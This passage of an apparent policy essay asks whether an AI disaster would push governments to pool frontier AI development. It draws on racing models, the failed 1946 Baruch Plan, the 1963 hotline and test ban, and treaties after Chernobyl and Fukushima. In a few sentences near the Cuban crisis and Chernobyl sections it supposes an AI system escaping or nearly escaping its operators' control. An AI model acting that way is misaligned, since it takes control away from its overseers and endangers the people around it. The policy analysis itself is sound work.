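Secrecy makes cooperation harder. At middling levels of risk, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can keep development in step with safety only if each discovers the other's progress quickly enough. Otherwise, a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before the other responds. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could speed up detection. In a separate model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that racing until disaster can sustain itself when monitoring is very poor, but not when it is perfect.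 Low trust has a similar effect to poor monitoring. A disaster would therefore do more to help governments cooperate if they already had some way to monitor each other.

### How far the assumptions hold

Most of these models give both players the same beliefs about risk. In the worked example, suppose an accident leads one government to raise its estimate of the risk from racing to 50 per cent, while the other thinks the accident was a fixable mistake and keeps its estimate at 20. The second government still expects 60 from cheating and 40 from pooling. If the first government understands this, it will race too. Even two equally frightened governments could end up racing if neither knew how frightened the other was. Abraham and colleagues therefore make cooperation depend on both verification and a shared assessment of the danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count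 than missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are often wrong, which would make both conditions harder to meet.

The winner-takes-all assumption is also doubtful. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive advantage, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could soon erase a lead. If the winner in the example gets 70 and the loser 30, cheating at the original 20 per cent risk brings only 30, so a pact worth 40 is stable even before an accident. Persuading governments that second place is tolerable might therefore encourage cooperation as much as frightening them would. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States may be racing a country that would have preferred to wait.

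A state's decisions also depend on leaders and groups whose interests can differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president facing elections may favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest. After a disaster, a frightened public might make racing politically damaging even where it is the best strategy in the model, while companies and armed forces might resist a pact that would benefit the country as a whole. The models also rely on governments still being able to negotiate and inspect afterwards, which a severe enough disaster might prevent.

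Finally, the models that allow cooperation mostly concern slowing or stopping separate programmes, and pooling would change the payoffs again. Working side by side should make secret progress easier to notice, but a state that later left to race alone would start from a stronger position because it would keep what its scientists had learned. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to his games could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Such cooperation would help an international AI monopoly keep other developers out, but it would not by itself lead states to pool development.

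## After Hiroshima: the failed plan for international ownership of atomic energy

In June 1946, ten months after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of the world's atomic industry, including those in the United States. This is the closest precedent for an international AI monopoly, because a formal offer to pool the technology followed an actual catastrophe. The offer had failed by the end of the year.

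The precedent is imperfect because the United States bombed Hiroshima deliberately, and many Americans believed the bombing had ended the war. Governments learned from Hiroshima how dangerous the bomb was, but also how useful it was to have one. From an AI accident, they might learn mainly about the danger.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. The Soviet Union agreed the next month to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created on 24 January 1946. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American position. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley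 Authority, a public power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did much of the drafting.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, first considered the obvious solution of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check compliance. They decided unanimously that this could not work while countries ran their own plants. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to watch all of them. One large plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Good scientists would not want such a dreary job, and people who did no research themselves could not recognise a factory built on an unfamiliar principle. Each country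 would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start secret work of its own.

Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own the uranium mines, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do its own research on explosives so that nobody overtook it. Countries and companies would keep the safer activities, such as medical research, under licence. Inspection would then be much simpler, because anyone else running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants thought this feasible because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. The computing limit in the 2023 plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium has a similar purpose, but better algorithms reduce the computing power needed, and nothing comparable was reducing the need for uranium.

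The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that if the system collapsed, no single country would be left with all of them. But the plan also relied on "denaturing", or mixing reactor fuel with another isotope to make it useless for bombs, which turned out not to be technically possible. Other scientists objected soon after the report came out on 28 March. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, convened a group of its leading scientists to examine the idea.

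The consultants left some of the hardest questions open, including what would happen to the existing bombs and how the UN would punish a country that broke the rules. Acheson's committee added in a covering letter that the plan did not commit the United States to stop making bombs at any particular time.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN, largely because Congress liked him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he added to the plan fixed penalties for building a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also demanded that no country be able to veto its own punishment. The UN Charter gave the five permanent members of the Security Council that power.

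A history of the Manhattan Project published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, treats enforcement as Baruch's one major change. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) adds that Baruch left mining and refining to private industry and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. Baruch's speech is vaguer. It lists a survey of the world's uranium among the Authority's earliest tasks. It also says the Authority should bring the ore under its "dominion", but leaves the form of control open.

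Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that began with disarmament.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority runs the dangerous plants, with a larger role for private companies in mining | Countries keep them |
| American bombs | The US gives them up in the last stage, with no date | The US gives them up once controls are working | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
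| Punishment | Not covered | Fixed penalties, with no veto | Each country punishes violators under its own law, and the veto stays |

While the delegates were still talking, the American armed forces exploded two atomic bombs among a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll, on 1 and 25 July. Rivalry between the services was a major reason for the tests, since the navy wanted to show that it still had a role in atomic war. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* took them as a sign that American talk of disarmament was not serious. On 1 August Truman put atomic technology under strict national control by signing the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon.

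In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly that Baruch's plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. At the end of December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so its abstention was enough to stop the plan.

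### A national monopoly at the same time

The bombing of Hiroshima also strengthened the case for keeping the bomb. In January 1946 Groves told Congress that the only choices were an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its dependable allies. He was already working on the second. American and British officials had been buying up uranium through a secret trust, and Groves claimed that by December 1945 it controlled 97 per cent of the world's output.

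The public was similarly divided. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a survey from September 1945 in which about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have it anyway. In October, 67 per cent wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17 per cent supported international control through the Security Council.

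The McMahon Act gave the American government ownership of all bomb material and of nearly all the plants that made it. It also banned the exchange of atomic information with other countries, even for industrial purposes, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. On paper, then, the secrecy would end if a plan like Baruch's succeeded. Baruch offered the other delegates a booklet about the bill at the end of his speech.

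Britain lost the most from the Act. It had started a bomb project before the United States, then sent its scientists to the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt had promised Churchill continued cooperation after the war. Truman did not know of the promise when he took office, and ignored it when he found out. Britain went back to building its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. If an AI disaster led Washington to take over its leading laboratories, allies who had shared their research might be shut out in the same way.

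### Why the plan failed

Any plan had to take effect in stages, and their order determined which country would take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium early, while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only leverage was American ignorance of their scientific progress and their uranium, and that the United States wanted them to give up both before it decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan put the first risk on the United States, which would disarm before anyone knew whether the controls worked.

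A better timetable might not have saved the plan. Inspectors with enough access to the Soviet Union to reassure Washington would also have learned which sites American bombers should target. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied one side without seeming an existential threat to the other. Similarly, a joint AI project would have to settle whether the leading country hands over its model weights before or after inspectors search its rivals' data centres.

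Stalin probably did not want an agreement on any timetable. He had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The historian David Holloway describes cables between Stalin and Molotov from late 1946 in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. Holloway cautions that, despite this apparent concession, the cables don't show that either man thought an agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb.

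Historians disagree about how much Soviet espionage mattered. News of a spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, a month before the consultants finished their report, and Truman then withdrew his support for civilian control of atomic energy at home. Katherine Sibley argues that spying undermined American trust in the Soviet Union, while Gregg Herken doubts that it had much effect on policy.

American politics made the negotiations harder. Byrnes had angered powerful members of Congress by leaving them out of his first attempts at atomic diplomacy, which is partly why Truman wanted someone like Baruch. The scientists who had campaigned for international control spent much of 1946 fighting over the McMahon bill, and the historian Barton Bernstein thinks this left them little time to examine what their government was proposing. Baruch had put so much emphasis on the veto that he could hardly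 compromise on it. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the veto barely mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided.

It is also unclear how seriously the American government meant its offer. Shane Maddock calls Baruch's plan an obvious propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe think Oppenheimer and the other consultants sincerely believed in their design, and that Truman was interested in international control for a time. But they think that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope and was negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would be blamed for the failure.

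Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that the plan would have failed even without several of these problems. Vladislav Zubok is slightly more open to another outcome, speculating that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe also mention this possibility, but as one of the radically different circumstances that success would have required. They seem right that better diplomacy would not have been enough, given how early Stalin committed himself. However, they admit that historians have studied the Soviet side much less than the American side. A single case also cannot show how often such an offer would fail.

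In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed that the United States order Moscow to accept the plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Later that year the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and Truman responded by going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, owns no national mines or power stations. It inspects facilities and can report a country to the Security Council, but it cannot impose penalties itself (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) applies this history to AI and suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted measures.

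### Whether leaders need a disaster

Some people who worry about AI believe that no disaster is needed for governments to act. They argue that politicians could wait after events such as Chernobyl because their own lives had not clearly been at risk. In their view, a single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, so leaders who understood this would treat it as seriously as a possible war. They cite the atomic bomb as one example, since governments grasped what atomic weapons could do before anyone had exploded one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only about the details.

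The claim about early understanding is correct. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt of an arms race in 1944. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years, and recommended sharing scientific information and international inspections. But Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime by discussing the subject with Soviet citizens, and Roosevelt came to see him as a possible security risk. The leaders who understood the bomb best continued to build it in secret.

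Detailed planning for international control began only after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute much of the delay to secrecy, since hardly anyone who might have drafted a plan knew that the bomb existed. It is therefore unclear whether people needed to see a city destroyed or only to learn about the weapon. Frontier AI is already public, and novels and magazine articles helped spread fear of atomic war after 1945, so vivid scenarios of an AI disaster might have some of the effect of a real one. Still, the only time a government offered to pool such a technology was after a catastrophe.

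The argument is weakest where it treats the disagreement as a matter of details. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who would disarm first, who would inspect whom, and who could punish violations, which together determine who controls the technology. Both governments understood that the bomb was dangerous, and each concluded that it should have the bomb until it could trust the other.

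An American bomb threatened Moscow much more than it threatened Washington, whereas an AI system that escaped control could kill the people who built it. A leader who believed this would have an important reason for restraint that Truman and Stalin lacked. But a shared fear can make a pact worth keeping without giving either side grounds to trust the other, as in the payoff example with two racing states.

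## The Cuban Missile Crisis and the narrow agreements that followed

In October 1962, sixteen years after the Baruch Plan stalled, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba. Within ten months they had agreed on a telegraph link between their capitals and a treaty that banned some nuclear tests and allowed others, but neither government revived the idea of international ownership. The crisis gives some idea of what rivals will agree to when an event badly frightens both of them but does little damage.

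### How near war came

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba despite President Kennedy's public warning not to. After an American spy plane found them, some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites and invade. Kennedy mobilised troops but began with a naval blockade, which gave both leaders time to negotiate. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The political scientist Joseph Nye, who later served in the Pentagon, thinks this was probably the closest the world has come to a major nuclear war (Nye (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*).

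The danger was greater than Kennedy knew. Soviet troops in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion. Soviet submarines near the blockade line each carried a nuclear torpedo, and the American crews trying to force them to the surface did not know this. An officer on one submarine later recalled that its captain, out of contact with Moscow, ordered the torpedo made ready before others calmed him down, though historians dispute parts of this account. Most of these facts became public only at reunions of veterans of the crisis in 1992 and 2002. They had no influence on the agreements of 1963, which responded to the smaller danger that the leaders had seen. The worst part of an AI near miss might also become public long after governments had settled on a response.

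### The hotline

During the crisis, a letter between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take many hours to encode, send, decode and translate. Towards the end, Khrushchev had his replies read out on Radio Moscow to save time.

On 20 June 1963, nearly eight months after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, the two governments signed a memorandum creating a direct line. It linked teleprinters rather than telephones. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup.

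The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, obliged each government to keep its part of the line working and to deliver any message promptly to its leader. It did not require either side to send messages or to be truthful in them. Most of the annex dealt with equipment. Each country would give four sets of teleprinters and a year's supply of spare parts to the other, and the Soviet Union would pay for the encoding machines at its end. The agreement took effect on the day it was signed.

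Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a State Department account, describes how both governments had suggested better communications before the crisis. The Americans included the idea in a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962. The Soviets added something similar to their own draft in July, but only as part of a programme for complete disarmament, which nobody expected soon. On 12 December 1962, six weeks after the crisis, the United States proposed a communications link as one of several measures that the two sides could adopt separately. The crisis had made both governments willing to have a hotline without the rest of the programme.

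Washington and Moscow both used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when the United States explained its fleet movements so that the Soviet Union would not misread them.

### Why the test ban left out underground tests

The history of the test ban began before the missile crisis. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was nearly twice as powerful as expected, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history based on declassified American documents, describes how fear of fallout spread around the world and became a political problem for the governments doing the testing.

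In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere as small as one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then suspended testing and, on 31 October, began negotiating a permanent ban.

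The talks got stuck on underground tests, because a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In January 1959 they announced new data suggesting that explosions and earthquakes were even harder to tell apart than the scientists had thought. The US Air Force had overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but the work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for years.

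Khrushchev saw inspectors as spies. He had some reason to, since Eisenhower's administration valued inspections partly as a way to get observers into a closed country. Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The two sides argued for years about how many visits to allow. The numbers below come from Burr and Montford, the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

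| Date | Inspections a year the US wanted | Inspections a year the USSR would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | About 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Some, for a complete ban | None |

Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. In the autumn of 1962 the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets apparently thought he had offered two to four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting the supposed offer, and Kennedy replied that there was no such offer. Kennedy was willing to go down to six or even five inspections, but the Soviets would not go higher. The two sides also had not agreed how an inspection would work.

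When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspection visits. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. As the JFK Library explains in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors on the ground. They finished in ten days, and the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, 281 days after the end of the crisis.

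### What the crisis added

The treaty was almost the same as an American and British draft from August 1962, two months before the crisis. The United States had been proposing bans of this kind since 1959, and Moscow had always refused. If the crisis contributed to the treaty, it did so mainly by changing Khrushchev's mind.

In the letters that ended the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both mentioned arms control, and Kennedy hoped that they could make "real progress" as they stepped back from danger. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that failure in Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that he had nothing more to gain from confrontation. Cameron follows the historian Marc Trachtenberg in tying the test ban to Germany. Moscow had long feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons, and had put pressure on West Berlin partly for that reason. A country that signed the test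 ban would find it much harder to develop a bomb. Once Khrushchev gave up threats, the treaty let the two powers deal with the German problem without singling out West Germany.

But Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban until the late spring of 1963, more than six months after the crisis. By then, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had been writing to him privately. On 10 June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech in which he promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt.

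Relations between the Soviet Union and China were also getting much worse. Kennedy wanted a test ban partly to stop China from getting the bomb, and Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation in Moscow, thought Khrushchev wanted one to isolate Beijing. Chinese envoys were in Moscow at almost the same time, attacking Soviet policy. This quarrel is hard to separate from the crisis, because China had ridiculed Khrushchev for backing down over Cuba. Some of the crisis's effect on the treaty may therefore have come from making the quarrel worse.

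Fear of fallout explains the treaty's scope better than it explains when the treaty was signed. The public had feared fallout since the mid-1950s, and the superpowers' tests in 1961 and 1962, more than 200 in all, must have added to the pressure. According to a commentary in The Huffington Post, the treaty can be considered mainly an environmental one.

Nye's work on how governments learn also suggests that a single fright is rarely enough. *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (Nye, 2011) argues that governments learn slowly, as new knowledge changes what they believe their interests are, and that the superpowers took decades to adapt to nuclear weapons. An earlier article, *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987), finds that the superpowers learned more in some of five areas than in others. The areas include control problems, proliferation and the stability of the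 arms race. This fits what happened after Cuba, when the two leaders quickly acted on what they had learned about how easily they could lose control of a confrontation, but had not learned to do without larger arsenals.

The crisis probably explains most of the hotline's timing. It seems to have been one of several reasons for accepting the test ban, whose text was already available. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, except that the window had to open in both Washington and Moscow.

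### What did not change

Because the deal over the missiles in Turkey was secret, the official story was that American strength had made Khrushchev retreat. In November 1962, Kennedy told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the United States had got its way because its conventional and nuclear forces were superior, and that the West should therefore strengthen both.

His administration made a similar argument for the test ban. According to Cameron, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that the treaty could increase the American lead because American scientists were better at testing underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, accepted the treaty on conditions that included further testing. In August 1963, the month the treaty was signed, American officials began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests.

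The Soviet leaders concluded that they had to catch up. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, reportedly told an American negotiator soon after the crisis that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. By common estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 3,000 warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s, while the American stockpile rose from about 25,000 to a peak of about 31,000 in 1967. Some of the Soviet missile programmes had started before the crisis, so the crisis does not explain the whole build-up. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the American strategist Paul Nitze, notes that the United States lost its strategic superiority in the years that followed.

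Nuclear testing also continued. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because it made underground testing routine. Some of these tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, which raised the question of whether they broke the treaty. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013), the two governments had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticise each other publicly about the leaks. France and China never signed the treaty, and together they exploded more than 70 devices in the atmosphere after 1963.

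The treaty still ended atmospheric testing by the countries that had done most of it, which Burr and Montford call a significant success for public health. But the day after the delegates initialled it, Khrushchev said that it did not mean an end to the arms race.

### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

Supporters of a step-by-step approach can reply that 1963 was only the beginning. Kennedy called the hotline a "first step" and hoped that broader measures would follow (Kennedy (1963)). The Option Space, a newsletter, argues that the hotline and the test ban became the "scaffolding" for much larger agreements. These were the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements of 1972, which froze the number of missile launchers and limited missile defences. If this is right,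 a modest agreement after an AI incident could eventually make pooling possible.

The argument has some support. In December 1962, the American secretary of state Dean Rusk began exploring an agreement against passing nuclear weapons to other countries, and the Office of the Historian traces the NPT back to that initiative. Cameron thinks the test ban mattered as part of a set of unwritten understandings about Germany that made later cooperation easier. Diplomats who had spent years arguing over verification also knew what the other side could accept.

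But the later treaties had causes of their own. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made American officials worry that many other countries would follow. The superpowers settled their main differences over the NPT only in the second half of 1966, when India seemed to be moving towards a bomb as well. So the NPT came about partly because the test ban had failed to stop China. SALT depended on the Soviet Union roughly matching the United States in missile launchers, which it did through the build-up that followed the Cuban crisis. The crisis may therefore have led to SALT as much through the arms race as through the agreements of 1963.

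The small steps also left the problem of inspection unsolved for a long time. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States created an agency for on-site inspections only in 1988, 25 years after the Moscow talks, to carry out a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia stopped allowing American inspections under a later treaty in 2022. The complete test ban that Kennedy wanted has made less progress, since countries did not sign one until 1996, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

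The partial test ban may have delayed a complete one. Once fallout declined, most people had less reason to care about underground explosions, and the weapons laboratories could keep testing with less opposition.

I would put the link between the first agreements and the later ones no higher than moderate.

The 1963 agreements made later talks easier but did not guarantee their success. The later treaties limited arsenals that each country continued to own and control, so even the successful talks produced nothing close to a pooled, joint project.

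### Why near misses favour small measures

Neither the hotline nor the test ban cost much. The hotline needed some cables and teleprinters, and the test ban made testing more expensive without stopping it. The two governments could agree to either measure without first settling Germany or disarmament. Compliance was easy to check, because operators could send a test message down the line and foreign instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere. Nye describes the superpowers as sharing an interest in avoiding nuclear war while they fought over political power, where one side's gain was the other's loss. The 1963 agreements served that shared interest while leaving the two countries largely free to go on competing.

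Pooling frontier AI development has none of these advantages. It would disadvantage the leading state and require intrusive inspection. Governments also could not adopt it piece by piece, because none would close its own programme without knowing who controlled the joint one and whether its rivals had closed theirs. The test ban survived without France and China, but an international AI monopoly would fail if even one capable country built frontier systems on its own.

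Negotiators rescued the test ban by dropping the part that needed inspectors, which would have done most to slow the arms race. After an AI near miss, governments might similarly restrict only what they can observe from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres or the public release of a model, and leave research inside existing laboratories unrestricted. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 has an even closer precedent in the hotline.

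An AI near miss could lead to more cooperation than the missile crisis did. In 1962 each government mainly feared the other, and better communication was an obvious remedy. A hotline would do little about an AI system that had nearly escaped its operators' control, so frightened governments might go further and work together on safety. But they could do much of that work while each kept its own programme.

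## When accidents, pandemics and financial crises led to international agreements

An AI disaster might resemble an industrial accident or an epidemic, where governments fear the same thing, more than the Cuban missile crisis. Seven well-known shocks fit that pattern more closely, although one, the ozone hole, was a discovery rather than a disaster. The times in the table are measured from the accident or attack, the scientific report of the ozone hole, the collapse of Lehman Brothers, or the declaration of an international health emergency over COVID-19.

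| Case | Harm and spread | Was the cause clear? | Existing institution | Ready solution | International result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Partial meltdown, with very little radiation released | Yes | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Mostly domestic reforms | Voluntary guidelines | 5 to 6 years |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Worldwide threat of skin cancer | Suspected, but not yet proven | UN Environment Programme | Limits on certain chemicals | Binding cuts | 28 months |
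| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths, mass evacuation, fallout across Europe | Yes, within hours | IAEA | The voluntary guidelines | Two conventions | 5 months |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Bank failures and recession in many countries | Mostly | Central banks, G20, Basel Committee | Stricter versions of existing bank rules | New board and standards, not legally binding | 7 months to 2 years |
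| Fukushima, 2011 | Three meltdowns, with damage mostly in Japan | Yes | IAEA | Existing treaties | Non-binding plan | 6 months |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Disabled computers in about 100 countries | The software flaw was, the attacker wasn't at first | None with authority over it | A software patch | No new agreement | None |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Millions of deaths worldwide | The virus was, its origin wasn't | World Health Organization (WHO) | Existing health regulations | Amended regulations, and a treaty not yet in force | 4 to 5 years |

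### The drafts that Three Mile Island left behind

When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, about 140,000 people left the area. The United States tightened its rules on emergency planning and the training of operators, and the American nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Other governments studied the American reports, but the accident had not harmed their countries.

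The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) describes how the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the IAEA to convene talks on a convention covering nuclear safety and emergency help. An attempt at a treaty on emergency help had already failed in the 1960s. Governments expected the new negotiations to be slow and decided to start with voluntary guidelines, which the IAEA issued on emergency help in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, negotiators could start from these texts.

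### How Sweden discovered Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn neighbouring countries. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) gives an hour-by-hour account of how they found out.

On Monday morning, radiation alarms went off at the gate of Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant as employees were leaving. They had just crossed open ground, and instruments inside the reactor buildings showed nothing unusual. The plant sent most of its staff away as a precaution. Soon a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast reported high readings, as did Finland and Denmark.

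At 12.15 officials alerted Sweden's defence research institute, which had a network of air-sampling stations for verifying nuclear test bans. The mixture of radioactive substances on a filter from Stockholm showed that they came from a reactor accident. The institute used weather data to trace the air back to the western Soviet Union and narrowed the source to five possible sites, including Chernobyl. It reported this at about one o'clock, three hours after the first warning.

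Sweden's embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet authorities about a serious nuclear accident, and they denied it. The embassy tried again that afternoon without success. Persson, a Swede who had helped to identify the accident, feared that he was wrong and had caused a political crisis without telling his bosses, according to Kyiv Post. Time reports that the denials lasted six hours. At nine that evening, a Moscow newsreader read a four-sentence statement admitting that an accident had damaged a reactor but giving no figures for casualties or radiation. Soviet experts gave a full account only in late August, at an IAEA meeting in Vienna.

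The Soviet Union failed to conceal the accident because other countries could detect it on their own. The fallout also gave them reason to care. In the worst-affected parts of Sweden, the ground held more than 100 times as much radioactive caesium as the average left by all past nuclear weapons tests. Farmers had to keep cows indoors, and much of the reindeer meat from those areas was unfit to sell.

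### How little the Chernobyl conventions required

The IAEA gave both Cold War blocs somewhere to negotiate. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had lawyers and nuclear engineers on its staff. Mikhail Gorbachev called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, and Ronald Reagan also supported collective work on safety. Negotiators finished two conventions in four months, and the IAEA's members adopted them on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion.

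The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The country responsible must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must also share any information it has that would help them limit the harm, such as the likely cause and the weather forecast.

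The convention sets no deadline in hours for reporting an accident and no radiation level above which countries must report one. It provides for no inspections or penalties. Its list of covered facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons, although countries may voluntarily report other accidents. A country can reject binding settlement of disputes when it joins, and can leave with a year's notice.

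The other treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires even less of a country asked for help. The country must promptly decide and say whether it can help, but it may refuse or charge for its assistance. Countries must also tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could make available, within the limits of their capabilities.

Neither convention regulated how a country builds or runs a reactor. If the notification convention had been in force in April 1986, Moscow would have had to warn Sweden, but it could have kept operating the same unsafe design. A treaty on power plant safety followed in 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports.

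This suggests that after a disaster, states could quickly agree to a duty to report serious AI incidents. But because of the border test, a treaty closely modelled on the 1986 text might not require anyone to report an AI system's near escape from a company's data centre if it did no harm abroad.

### Fukushima and Germany's phase-out

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. Six months after the accident, the IAEA's members adopted a non-binding Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. According to the IAEA, the plan's legal section mainly stressed implementing existing treaties.

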